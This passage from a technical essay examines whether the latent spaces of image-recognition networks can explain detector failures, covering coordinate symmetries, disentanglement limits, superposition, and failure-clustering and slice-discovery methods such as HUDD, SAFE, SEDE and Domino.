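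However, a latent space is small only compared with pixel space. The detector described earlier has 256 latent dimensions, and splitting each in two would produce 2²⁵⁶ cells, a 78-digit number. The approach saves samples only if the images occupy a small part of that space, or if a few dimensions or directions account for most of the misses. The miss rate also has to be roughly even within each group. Otherwise, a few people whom the detector nearly always misses can go unnoticed in the group's average among hundreds whom it finds, just as they can in the overall average.

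## Does the mathematics allow a latent dimension to have one meaning?

A detector's outputs cannot establish what a latent dimension means, because another detector with exactly the same outputs can have entirely different latent axes. Suppose an engineer notices that a detector misses most pedestrians for whom latent dimension 17 is high, and that many of those pictures are dark. To claim in the safety argument that dimension 17 measures darkness, the engineer needs extra information or assumptions. Theorists have worked out which information or assumptions are enough to fix the meaning of an axis.

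### The same detector with different axes

The last step of many networks is a weighted sum. With latent vector z and weights w, the pedestrian score w·z is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ and so on. Now take any invertible matrix A, meaning any linear change of coordinates that can be undone. Replace z by Az, and w by the inverse transpose of A times w. The new score is

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Az) = wᵀA⁻¹Az = w·z

so every image gets the same score as before. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, calls this a gauge freedom, the physicists' term for a choice of coordinates that has no observable effect.

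Here is an invented case with two dimensions. Let z₁ measure how dark the picture is and z₂ how much of the person is behind something. The weights are (−2, −1), so both factors lower the score. A pedestrian at (3, 1) scores −7. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives the coordinates

z₁′ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and z₂′ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The pedestrian is now at (1.41, 2.83), the weights are (−0.71, −2.12), and the score is still −7. If the picture gets darker and z₁ rises from 3 to 4, both new coordinates rise by 0.71. If z₂ rises by 1 instead, z₁′ falls by 0.71 and z₂′ rises by 0.71. Each new coordinate therefore depends on both darkness and occlusion.

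The two versions of the detector miss exactly the same people, so the rotation does not change the miss rate or the list of failing images. It also preserves the information about darkness, since z₁ = (z₁′ + z₂′)/√2, and anyone with brightness measurements could find this direction in the rotated space. Both versions therefore have a direction that tracks darkness, but that direction is one of the latent dimensions only in the original version.

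A latent space can also contain coordinates that don't affect the output. If we add a third coordinate that records clothing colour and give it a weight of zero, every score stays the same, although a plot of the space may now separate people by clothing colour. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a general rule that the outputs determine a property of the latent space only if every permitted way of building the same input-output function shares that property. An engineer who can read clothing colour from the latent vectors has therefore not shown that the detector uses it.

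### Clusters depend on the scale of the axes

A rotation leaves all distances alone, but most other choices of A do not. Take four pedestrians whom the detector missed, and multiply the darkness coordinate by 10 while dividing its weight by 10:

| Missed pedestrian | Original (z₁, z₂) | Rescaled (10z₁, z₂) |
|---|---|---|
| By day, in clear view | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| By night, in clear view | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
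| By day, half hidden | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| By night, half hidden | (1, 3) | (10, 3) |

An algorithm that splits these four points into two compact clusters will separate clear from half-hidden people in the original space, but day from night in the rescaled one. An analyst would therefore blame occlusion in the first space and darkness in the second, even though the two detectors give the same output for every image.

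The effect is also sizeable in trained networks. Cain took a small image classifier, applied linear maps to its last hidden layer, and adjusted the final weights to compensate. A map that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others left every prediction unchanged but gave 37% of images a different nearest neighbour, measured by the angle between latent vectors. A pure rotation changed neither the predictions nor the nearest neighbours.

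That angle is usually measured by cosine similarity. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) shows that this measure can give arbitrary results for some simple models, because training leaves the scale of each dimension free. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that this freedom disappears if training keeps all embeddings at length one. That seems right, so there is reason to check how a model was trained before clustering its embeddings. But the axes are still arbitrary even with this constraint, because rotating all the embeddings together leaves the angles unchanged.

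As a remedy, Cain suggests whitening, which rescales the space so that the data have the same spread in every direction. Two analysts who whiten will get the same distances even if they start from different versions of the detector. But whitening doesn't determine which differences between pedestrians matter. In the example above, it turns the four points into the corners of a square, which removes the preference for either split.

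### What singles out the axes in practice

Besides computing weighted sums, real networks usually apply an activation function to each coordinate separately between layers. The most common is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. ReLU turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If an engineer first rotates the vector by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1). So an engineer can't rotate the vector before ReLU and undo the rotation afterwards without changing the result.

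Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which linear changes each common activation function permits. With no activation function, any invertible matrix is permitted. ReLU permits only reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. This makes individual units more promising candidates for a meaning, but the clusters can still change, because multiplying one coordinate by 10 is permitted and alters the distances between points.

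Godfrey and colleagues also checked whether the difference shows up in what units respond to. When they rotated the axes of a layer that ends in a ReLU in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, the share of units that matched a human concept fell. Rotation caused no such drop in two networks without an activation function at that point. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested the cause more directly by designing activation functions that act along directions other than the usual axes. When he trained small autoencoders with them, the latent vectors gathered around the new directions instead of the usual axes.

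Regularisation, which penalises large weights or activations during training, can also break the symmetry. Penalising the sum of absolute values pushes the network towards using few coordinates at a time, because (3, 0) scores 3 while its rotated version, (2.12, 2.12), scores 4.24. Penalising the sum of squares doesn't favour any rotation, because both points score 9.

Two training runs may still arrive at different axes. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that the directions of individual units matter to a network, but that networks trained from different starting weights don't share them. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch between two separately trained copies of a smaller classifier, ResNet-18. With the best pairing of units, the average error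 was 0.38 of the latent space's width. Allowing a rotation reduced it to 0.21, and allowing any linear map reduced it to 0.18. Retraining a detector may therefore move the representation of darkness from dimension 17 to a mix of several others, so a safety argument that mentions dimension 17 would need checking after every update.

### Why unlabelled images are not enough

Many researchers hoped to avoid the problem by training a generative model whose axes line up with the real factors behind the images. In such a representation, called disentangled, changing one factor, such as darkness, changes only one coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that training on unlabelled images can't guarantee a disentangled representation.

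Their theorem assumes at least two factors that are statistically independent, with a joint probability density p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…. It states that there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, while almost everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. The proof constructs f in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which makes it uniform between 0 and 1.
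2. Convert each percentile into the matching value of a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the result with a matrix that has no zero entries. A cloud of independent standard bell curves looks the same from every angle, so its distribution doesn't change.
4. Undo the first two steps.

Suppose darkness and occlusion are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and a picture has darkness 0.84 and occlusion 0.50. Converting these values to the bell curve gives (1, 0). The 45-degree rotation turns this into (0.71, 0.71), which converts back to (0.76, 0.76). A picture at (0.50, 0.50) stays where it is. Raising darkness alone from 0.50 to 0.84 therefore moves both new coordinates from 0.50 to 0.76.

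The new coordinates are as independent and uniform as the old ones, and a decoder that first undoes f produces the same pictures with the same frequencies. A learning method trained only on the pictures therefore cannot distinguish the two sets of coordinates, and any representation it learns that is disentangled with respect to one set is entangled with respect to the other.

The theorem covers arbitrary data, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that real images may have structure that favours the right solution. Locatello and colleagues looked for signs of this by training more than 12,000 models, combining six variants of the variational autoencoder, six strengths of regularisation, 50 random seeds and seven sets of simple images. The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength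 together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Some models were good, but the researchers found no reliable way to identify them without the true factors. They also took settings that had scored well on one dataset and measure and applied them to others. The resulting model matched or beat a randomly chosen one in 55% of trials.

The percentages come from old models and toy images, so they are weak evidence of what current systems can do. The theorem still holds, and later work has focused on what is needed in addition to the images.

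### Extra information that restores identifiability

A representation is identifiable if the data and the assumptions fix it uniquely, apart from some stated ambiguity. How much ambiguity remains depends on what the engineer adds:

| Added to the images | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Only the assumption that factors are independent | Infinitely many curved mixtures |
| Class labels | A linear map |
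| An auxiliary variable, such as the time | Order and each factor's own, possibly curved, scale; in the simplest case a linear map |
| Pairs that differ in one known factor, if only a linear map is left | The unit of measurement |
| Non-negative units and a penalty on activity | Order and scale |
| Factors that are rarely active | Order and scale |

The auxiliary variable comes from independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals. Suppose two microphones each record a different blend of two people's voices. ICA can recover the voices if the blending is linear and the voices don't follow a bell curve, because a blend of independent signals is closer to a bell curve than the original signals are. Images are harder because their factors combine nonlinearly, and nonlinear ICA has the same problem that Locatello's theorem describes. An auxiliary variable such as time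 of day helps because mixtures of the factors that look independent across all the data can be correlated within a subset. Suppose that in pictures taken at dusk, darkness and occlusion are independent, with standard deviations of 2 and 1. Their 45-degree mixtures then have a correlation of 0.6 at dusk, even if the mixtures are uncorrelated over the whole day.

Class labels can play a similar part. Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, proved that an ordinary classifier recovers the underlying factors up to a linear map. They assume that each class is a cloud of a particular shape around its own centre, that there are many well-spread centres, and that training finds the best possible solution. In simulations with five factors and 100 classes, a linear readout recovered 99.8% of the variance in the factors. This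 fell to 82% with 20 factors, and to 66% with five factors but very tight classes. They also trained a classifier on photographs of a robot arm to recognise only the category of object. A linear readout of its latent vectors predicted the object's horizontal position with a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.14 from the raw pixels.

The theorem in Zhou and Klindt's *Complete or Sparse* (2026) recovers only as many independent directions as the labels depend on, which is at most one fewer than the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, that could be as many as 999. A classifier that separates pedestrians from background has two classes, so the theorem guarantees only one direction, the pedestrian score the engineer already has. Detectors also learn the height and position of the box, which may determine a little more of the latent space, but the theorem doesn't cover that. Darkness may well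 be readable from a pedestrian detector's latent space, and an engineer can test this, but the label "pedestrian" gives no mathematical reason to expect it.

A linear map matches each factor to a single axis only under further conditions. Zhou and Klindt prove that each unit will encode exactly one factor if the factors and activations are never negative, training keeps the activations small, and there are exactly as many units as factors. Nobody knows how many factors a street scene has, so an engineer can't check the last condition.

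Pairs of images are more practical. Suppose training recovers the factors up to an unknown linear map A. An engineer renders the same street twice, changing only the darkness, and subtracts one latent vector from the other. The difference is the first column of A, up to scale. In the rotated example it is (0.71, 0.71), and a pair that differs only in occlusion gives (−0.71, 0.71). Once the engineer has a column for every factor, she can invert A and read each factor separately. Any factor she left out can still affect the other readings. Real photographs taken at different hours also differ in much more than darkness.

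Assumptions about how images arise can replace some of these data. Nelson and colleagues assume that distances between images roughly match distances between the factors behind them, and apply ICA to the latent space of a plain autoencoder. They scored how far each coordinate encodes just one factor. On four sets of images, three of them synthetic, their method averaged 0.65, against 0.39 without ICA and 0.59 for a well-known specialised method. This is consistent with Locatello's theorem because the assumption about distances rules out most of the scrambled descriptions. But the researchers used the true factors to choose among their trained models, which an engineer with unlabelled road images could not do.

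### More features than dimensions

There may be no right set of axes to look for, although the discussion so far has assumed that one exists, even if the data didn't reveal it. The reason is superposition, which means that a layer encodes more features (properties that the network represents) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks and argued that it also explains much of what researchers see in large ones.

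Three features can share two dimensions if they point in directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | z₁ | z₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Pushchair | 0.5 | −0.87 |
| Reflective vest | −1 | 0 |

To read a feature, the next layer multiplies the latent vector by that feature's direction entry by entry, adds the products, and sets a negative result to zero. If only an umbrella is present, the reading is 1 for umbrella and −0.5 for each of the other two features, and the negative readings become zero. The same holds when only one of the other features is present, so two dimensions can carry three features without error as long as they appear one at a time.

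Errors arise when features occur together. Someone with an umbrella and a pushchair gives the vector (1, 0), and the readings are 0.5 for umbrella, 0.5 for pushchair and 0 for vest. If the next layer needs a reading of at least 0.6, it detects neither. When each feature appears in 5% of images, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of images. At 50% each, they would coincide in half of them. Superposition therefore suits rare features, and its errors fall on unusual combinations, which are also the cells of the operational design domain that are hardest to fill with test data.

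The example also shows why one unit can respond to unrelated things. The first coordinate is 0.5 for an umbrella and 0.5 for a pushchair, so its value doesn't reveal which is there. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. Rotating the axes might align one of them with a single feature, but three features can't each have their own axis when there are only two. The three directions still have clear meanings, and researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for such directions in trained networks. Success depends on how rarely the features occur together. In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, an unsupervised search recovered the factors with an average correlation of about 0.86 when only one was active at a time, and did notably worse as more were active together.

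*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, cites a proof that random starting weights can produce polysemantic units even when a layer has more units than features, so such units don't prove that the layer is overcrowded. The survey also describes toy models in which the features that reduce the training loss most get their own dimensions, while less useful features share dimensions or are not represented. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that safety-critical features may need cleaner directions than superposition provides. Nothing in ordinary training favors such directions for safety-critical features. A wheelchair, for example, hardly affects the average loss if few training images contain one, even though it matters a great deal to the person using it.

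### Identifiable factors without names

Nelson and colleagues distinguish two meanings of "identifiable". Statistical identifiability means that repeated training runs give the same representation, up to some simple transformation. Structural identifiability is the stronger claim that the representation matches the factors that produced the data. A safety argument that refers to a factor in words needs people to be able to say what the factor is and recognise it in a new picture, which neither kind of identifiability provides.

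A factor can be useful even if nobody has named what it represents. When Nelson and colleagues applied ICA to a model of cell microscopy images, the new coordinates made it easier to detect genetic changes in batches of cells that the classifier had not seen. For the gene MTOR, the average detection score (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.663 to 0.705, while a random rotation of the whitened space gave 0.679.

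In a car's perception network, a stable factor might turn out to be a blend of wet asphalt, low sun and glare on the lens. A runtime monitor could use it to predict misses, but it would be no more help in collecting test images than an unnamed region of the latent space, and nobody could write it into the operational design domain. Conversely, a property with a clear name may have no single factor. A network may represent children through height, proportions and posture, for example, with no separate factor for age. Many named properties are also correlated, as darkness and rain are in a northern winter, so a method that assumes independent factors may separate properties differently from the people who have to use the result. Zhou and Klindt concede that even whether a true set of sparse factors exists may be a question that "no amount of data or theory will settle".

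People therefore have to supply the names. In *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications*, Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2019) listed 49 attribute values for German traffic signs, covering properties such as shape, colour and pictogram, and fitted a linear map from a classifier's last hidden layer to that list. When the classifier mistook an "end of no overtaking" sign for "no overtaking", the map produced the attributes round, red, crossed out, cars and no number, a combination that no sign in their list has. This exposed the error and pointed to colour as the problem. The 49 values did not include the likely cause, red fringing from the camera lens, which the researchers found by looking at the pictures.

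## Does grouping the failing images reveal why a network fails?

Brunner and colleagues listed their attributes before they looked at any errors. An engineer without such a list can instead collect the failing images, use an algorithm to group them, and look for what the images in each group have in common. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg have developed this approach with IEE Sensing, which makes sensors for car interiors. They call the groups root-cause clusters because they assume that the images in a group fail for the same reason. The clusters make many failures much easier to survey, but it is less clear that they reveal causes, because most of these methods never compare the failures with the images that the network got right.

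### Grouping by what drove the output

The first of the methods is HUDD, short for heatmap-based unsupervised debugging of deep neural networks, and it uses the inner layers of the tested network. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, do not cluster the latent vectors directly. They first calculate how much each neuron contributed to the wrong answer, using a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the network's output score and passes it backwards, layer by layer. Each neuron k divides its relevance R among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to their activation a times the weight w of the connection. In simple layers, negative weights count as zero:

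R_i = Σ_k ( a_i w⁺_ik / Σ_j a_j w⁺_jk ) · R_k

Suppose a neuron with relevance 10 has two inputs, with activations 2 and 1 and weights 3 and 4. The inputs contribute 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × 4 = 4, so they receive relevance 6 and 4. The relevances of all the neurons in a layer form that layer's heatmap. In AlexNet, an older image classifier used in most of the tests, one layer's heatmap has 43,264 entries.

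HUDD then works as follows:

1. Compute a heatmap for every failing image at every layer, and rescale the values so that layers are comparable.
2. Within each layer, measure the distance between every pair of heatmaps.
3. Treat each image as its own cluster, and keep merging the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. Choose the number of clusters at which further splitting barely makes them tighter.
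4. Keep the layer with the tightest clusters, weighted by size.

The distance sums the differences over all entries, so a layer can look looser just because it has many neurons. The last step may therefore favour small layers.

In one test, a network that classified a driver's gaze into eight directions failed on 5,371 of 132,630 simulated eye images. HUDD sorted the failures into 16 clusters, so an engineer who looks at five images from each cluster inspects 80 in total. In some clusters the pupil was barely visible, and in others the gaze was close to the border between two directions. One cluster held eyes looking straight ahead, which none of the eight directions covered. The network's 96% accuracy did not reveal this problem, and more training images would not have fixed it, because the network needed a ninth class.

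The simulator recorded the settings behind each image, so the researchers could check the clusters against them. They listed values likely to cause trouble, such as angles on the border between two classes. They then counted the clusters that gathered near one of these values and varied at most half as much in that setting as the failing images overall. Both conditions held for 13 of 15 clusters for gaze, 15 of 17 for head pose, and 8 of 14 for a network that detects closed eyes. The two remaining head-pose clusters showed white teeth, which were absent from the training images. These are plausible causes, but any grouping by similarity will reduce variation in some property, so the check mainly shows that the clusters are coherent.

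If the clusters capture the causes of failure, retraining on images chosen with their help should fix more errors than retraining on other images. Fahmy and colleagues tested this on six tasks with their method, HUDD. Retraining on images chosen with HUDD raised head-pose accuracy from 44.1% to 68.1%, but randomly chosen new images raised it to 66.3%. Over the six tasks, HUDD beat the better of two simple baselines by only 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, so most of the improvement came from having more data.

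### Grouping by appearance

Companies often buy networks whose inner layers they can't modify or even inspect. *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs* (Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues, 2022) presents SAFE, a method designed for such networks that takes its features from another network. SAFE scales each failing image to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it through VGG-16, a classifier trained on the ImageNet photographs, which turns the image into 512 numbers. Principal component analysis then reduces these to 256 numbers, one for each of the directions along which the images vary most.

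The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, finds dense regions. A point is a core point if it has at least a minimum number of neighbours within a set distance. Core points within that distance of each other join the same cluster, along with their other neighbours, and DBSCAN discards the remaining points as noise. Clusters can therefore have any shape, and the user doesn't have to choose the number of clusters beforehand. For 1,580 head-pose failures, SAFE set the minimum at nine neighbours and found 20 clusters. SAFE uses the tested network only to determine which images count as failures.

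SAFE nevertheless found more of the values expected to cause trouble than HUDD did. For gaze, SAFE's clusters covered a median of 92% of these values, compared with 71% for HUDD. For head pose, the medians were 80% for SAFE and 60% for HUDD.

Neither method names the feature that the images in a cluster share, so a person has to look at them. Attaoui and colleagues tested how well this works with 19 doctoral students. Each student saw three sets of 5, 10 and 15 images, taken from different SAFE clusters, and picked the common feature from a list. They were right in 89%, 84% and 74% of cases, respectively. The differences are not statistically significant, and they give no reason to think five images are too few.

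The task was much easier than an engineer's, though, because people only had to recognise the right answer in a list, for example that the eyes are looking at the middle of the picture, while an engineer has to think of it. All the sets also came from actual clusters, so the study doesn't show how often people would find a convincing common feature in five unrelated failures, which is the risk for an engineer when a cluster is meaningless.

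### Planting causes and looking for them

Measuring whether clusters match causes requires failures with known causes. In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2023) took images that a network had handled correctly and altered them until it failed, so the alteration must have caused each failure. Some of the nine alterations affected the whole picture: noise, blur, darkness and a shrunken image with a black border. The others added a hand, a mask, sunglasses or eyeglasses to a face, or put an unfamiliar object such as a washing machine on a car's back seat. The researchers mixed these images with ordinary failures and tried to recover the planted causes.

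They did this for six tasks: head pose, gaze, drowsiness, steering angle, unattended children and the positions of other cars. For each task they compared 99 pipelines, covering every combination of 11 ways to extract features, three options for reducing the number of dimensions and three clustering algorithms. They scored the results by purity and coverage. The purity of a cluster is the share of its images that have its most common planted cause. A cause counts as covered if it accounts for at least 90% of the images in some cluster.

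The best pipelines used features from networks pretrained on ImageNet, with no further training. They reduced the features to two dimensions with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together, and clustered the result with DBSCAN:

| Source of features | Average purity | Causes covered | Rarer causes covered | Clusters per covered cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 96.7% | 85% | 6.2 |
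| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 93.3% | 71% | 6.6 |
| Inception-V3 | 90.7% | 100% | 82% | 5.6 |

Attaoui and colleagues recommend the VGG-16 version because it handles rarer causes best. It covered 28 of the 29 combinations of task and planted cause, but produced 174 clusters, 77 of them for head pose. An engineer therefore can't infer the number of causes from the number of clusters. K-means, which divides the points among a chosen number of centres, gave only 19 clusters with VGG-16 features, but these covered only 17 of the 29 combinations.

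The fourth column of the table comes from a further experiment with 60 sets of failures, in which the frequency of each cause varied. "Rarer" means that a cause accounts for less than 18% of the failures, which is not very rare. The recommended pipeline still covered over 90% of the causes that made up 5% to 20% of the failures, but no pipeline did well on causes below 5%. The paper's abstract says that the good results hold even for causes found in a small percentage of failing images, but this is true only down to about 5%.

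Many dangerous causes will be rarer than that, and a good detector leaves few failures to cluster. If a detector misses 5% of the 348 foreground pedestrians in Feifel's validation set, it misses about 17. A cause behind 5% of those misses would account for less than one image.

### What a pure cluster means

Somebody had to name each cause in order to plant it, and darkness and sunglasses are also easy to see. The study shows that clustering can recover causes like these, but real causes may be less visible, or may be combinations that nobody would think to plant.

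The researchers also checked failures they had not planted, on three of the tasks. The recommended pipeline covered all the known causes, with a purity of 87%. But the researchers had inferred these causes from simulator settings, so the causes again had names. The test for coverage was also looser, since a cause only had to be the most common one in some cluster. Failures that couldn't be tied to a setting were left out, and the head-pose test used only 865 of the 1,580 images on which the network had failed.

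The best pipelines also group images in the latent space of a separate model, VGG-16, rather than that of the tested network. The high purity of their groups therefore shows that VGG-16 separates blurred pictures from dark ones, but not that the tested network treats two blurred faces alike.

HUDD's heatmaps do depend on the tested network, but they scored worse on average. Attaoui and colleagues suggest this is because a heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the output, whereas blur affects the whole image. Two blurred faces, one with a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes, may end up in different clusters. This counts against HUDD if blur is treated as the correct explanation. But if the network relied on different parts of the two faces, keeping them apart may be more useful to an engineer who wants to know why it failed.

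Part of the gap also comes from the clustering rather than the heatmaps. Combined with UMAP and DBSCAN, HUDD's heatmaps reached 99% purity on planted causes in the gaze, drowsiness and head-pose tasks. On unplanted causes, this combination had the highest purity of all 99 pipelines, at 92%, though it covered 91% of those causes and the recommended pipeline covered all of them. These results make it premature to rule out the tested network's own latent space.

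None of the six tasks is pedestrian detection. Four concern the inside of a car, where a face, an eye or a seat fills most of the picture. The closest task is finding the positions of other cars, but there an image counted as a failure if it contained any false detection, so the study didn't examine misses. Also, if a detector misses one of 20 people in a street scene, features of the whole image would mostly describe the street. The engineer would have to crop the missed person first, which again requires a label.

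### The pedestrians whom the detector found

Even perfectly pure clusters can mislead if they contain only failures. Suppose a detector misses 200 of 10,000 pedestrians, and 120 of the 200 wear dark clothes. A clustering algorithm might well put these 120 together, and anyone who looked at five of them would notice the clothes. Whether the clothes matter depends on how many of the other pedestrians wear them:

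| Pedestrians in dark clothes | Miss rate in dark clothes | Miss rate in other clothes |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (20%) | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| 6,000 (60%) | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 9,000 (90%) | 1.3% | 8.0% |

The 200 failing images can be identical in all three cases, and so can the clusters. In the first case dark clothes go with a sixfold risk, in the second they make no difference, and in the third the detector does much worse on people in light clothes. Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

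P(miss | dark) / P(miss) = P(dark | miss) / P(dark)

Clustering the failures can at most provide P(dark | miss), the share of missed people who wear dark clothes. The engineer also needs the base rate, P(dark), which requires looking at the people the detector found as well. The planted causes avoid this problem because the researchers knew that the network had handled each image correctly before the alteration, but nobody knows this about pedestrians missed on the road.

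A related difficulty arises when HUDD uses its clusters to choose new images for retraining. Every new image has a closest cluster, even if the network handles that image correctly. HUDD therefore takes only the closest images, up to the expected number of failures. This limits how many harmless images it picks, but it does not measure how often the network succeeds on images that resemble a cluster. Methods that search the failing and correct cases together avoid this problem.

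The simplest way to check a suspected cause in an existing cluster, such as dark clothing, is to label that property in a random sample of all pedestrians and compare the miss rates with and without it. If pedestrians with the property are missed more often, the network has a weakness there, but the property may not be the cause, since people in dark clothes may also be out later at night.

### Turning a cluster into a rule

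A simulator can supply the missing successes, and it can also vary one property while leaving others alone. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022), in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems*, use one in a method called SEDE. It begins with HUDD clusters of real photographs on which a network failed. For each cluster it runs three searches with genetic algorithms, which repeatedly alter and recombine simulator settings and keep the most promising results:

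1. Find varied simulated faces whose heatmaps fall within the cluster.
2. Near each of these, find a face on which the network fails.
3. Near each failing face, find one that the network handles correctly.

An algorithm then learns rules that separate the failing faces from the correct ones by their settings, such as the head being turned sideways by more than 50.34 degrees. The last search helps rule out coincidences. If all the failing faces happen to have blue eyes, a nearly identical blue-eyed face that causes no error is evidence against eye colour as the explanation.

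However, for every setting that the learned rules don't mention, SEDE adds the range found among the failing faces to the final expression. This is useful because the correct faces are so similar to the failing ones that both may share a condition that matters, such as a head tilted upwards, and the rules would then omit it. But this step can also bring back coincidences, so a range in the expression isn't necessarily a cause of the failures.

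To test the expressions, Fahmy and colleagues generated 500 new faces for each of 26 clusters. For one head-pose network, accuracy fell from 87.0% on random simulated faces to between 6.2% and 79.8%, depending on the cluster. Across three networks, the drop was statistically significant for 25 of the 26 clusters. Unlike HUDD's evaluation, this comparison includes a base rate, but it comes from randomly chosen simulator settings, and real cars will have a different mix of faces and lighting.

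Retraining on faces generated from the expressions also worked better than retraining on HUDD's selection. It raised another head-pose network's accuracy on real photographs from 51.0% to 69.7%, compared with 60.7% for images chosen by HUDD and 55.6% for random ones. This is better evidence that the expressions capture something relevant to the failures. But the test photographs all showed the same person, so the size of the gain may not carry over to other drivers.

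SEDE can only express a cause in terms of the simulator's settings. It failed to do so for five of the 31 original clusters. For four, the search found no simulated face that belonged to the cluster. For the fifth, it found no face that made the network fail, possibly because the cause was jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw. The researchers had no industrial case with road images and tested only faces. A simulator for studying missed pedestrians would need settings for umbrellas, pushchairs, glare on wet asphalt and anything else that might matter, all of which somebody would have to think of in advance.

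## Do automatically found weak slices correspond to anything people can name?

Most slice discovery methods search all the test images, not just the failures, for parts of a latent space where errors are unusually common. The slices they return nearly always have a high error rate, since that is what the methods look for. It is much less certain that the slices match anything people can name. When researchers checked people's descriptions of such slices, many were wrong, and the descriptions that fitted the images best were no more reliable than the rest.

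### Searching with a ball, a mixture and a plane

The simplest method works in the last hidden layer of the tested network. d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, look there for a ball-shaped region in which the network's average loss is as high as possible. (The loss is the penalty used in training, and it is largest when the network is confidently wrong.) The ball has a centre μ and a precision τ, and an image with latent vector xᵢ gets the weight

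kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

An image at the centre counts fully, and one beyond a certain distance doesn't count at all. If ℓᵢ is the loss on image i, Spotlight chooses μ and τ to

maximise Σ kᵢℓᵢ / Σ kᵢ, subject to Σ kᵢ ≥ S

Without the minimum size S, the ball would shrink to the image with the highest loss. For image models, d'Eon and colleagues set S to 2% of the data, because the images in smaller spotlights had no common theme and larger spotlights were too broad. To find more weak regions, the method lowers the losses of the images already covered and searches again.

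For a network that predicted gender from photographs of faces, five spotlights seemed to show faces in profile, young children, shadowed or obscured faces, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. The researchers named these groups by looking at the pictures. Spotlights, like clusters based on distance, depend on the scale of the latent axes.

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, search a different space, that of CLIP. This is a separate model that places images and short texts in one shared latent space, so that a picture of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". Domino treats the test set as a mixture of slices. Each slice Sⱼ makes up some share of the data and has its own bell-shaped cloud of embeddings z, its own mix of true labels y and its own mix of predictions ŷ. The method adjusts all of these to maximise

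Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

When γ is zero, Domino groups images only by their embeddings. A larger γ favours slices whose images share a label and a prediction, such as pedestrians the network classified as background.

Domino then picks a description from a long list of phrases. It takes the average embedding of the slice, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and chooses the phrase whose embedding t gives the largest value of

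t · (z̄_slice − z̄_class)

For a slice of missed pedestrians, the subtraction removes what pedestrians have in common, so the phrase describes what sets this slice apart.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 settings they had built, each with a known weakness caused by a type of example that was rare in training, a misleading correlation or wrong labels. Domino found 36% of the weak slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For ordinary photographs, it ranked the right name first among thousands of phrases in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of weakness, and among the top ten in 49% to 57%. This is far better than chance, but the top phrase was still wrong in most settings.

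Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, also use CLIP, but they look for a direction. Their method, which later comparisons call SVM-FD, fits a support vector machine to the images of one class. This is a simple classifier that looks for the flat boundary that best separates two groups, here the network's successes (cᵢ = +1) and its failures (cᵢ = −1):

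minimise ½‖w‖² + C · Σ max(0, 1 − cᵢ(w·zᵢ + b))

The first term favours a wide gap between the groups, the second penalises images that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and C sets the balance between the two terms. The direction of failure is at right angles to the boundary, and an image resembles the failures more as its value of w·z + b falls. To name the direction, the method takes the embedding of each candidate caption, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache", and subtracts the embedding of the plain caption "a photo of a person". It then picks the caption whose difference points most strongly towards failure.

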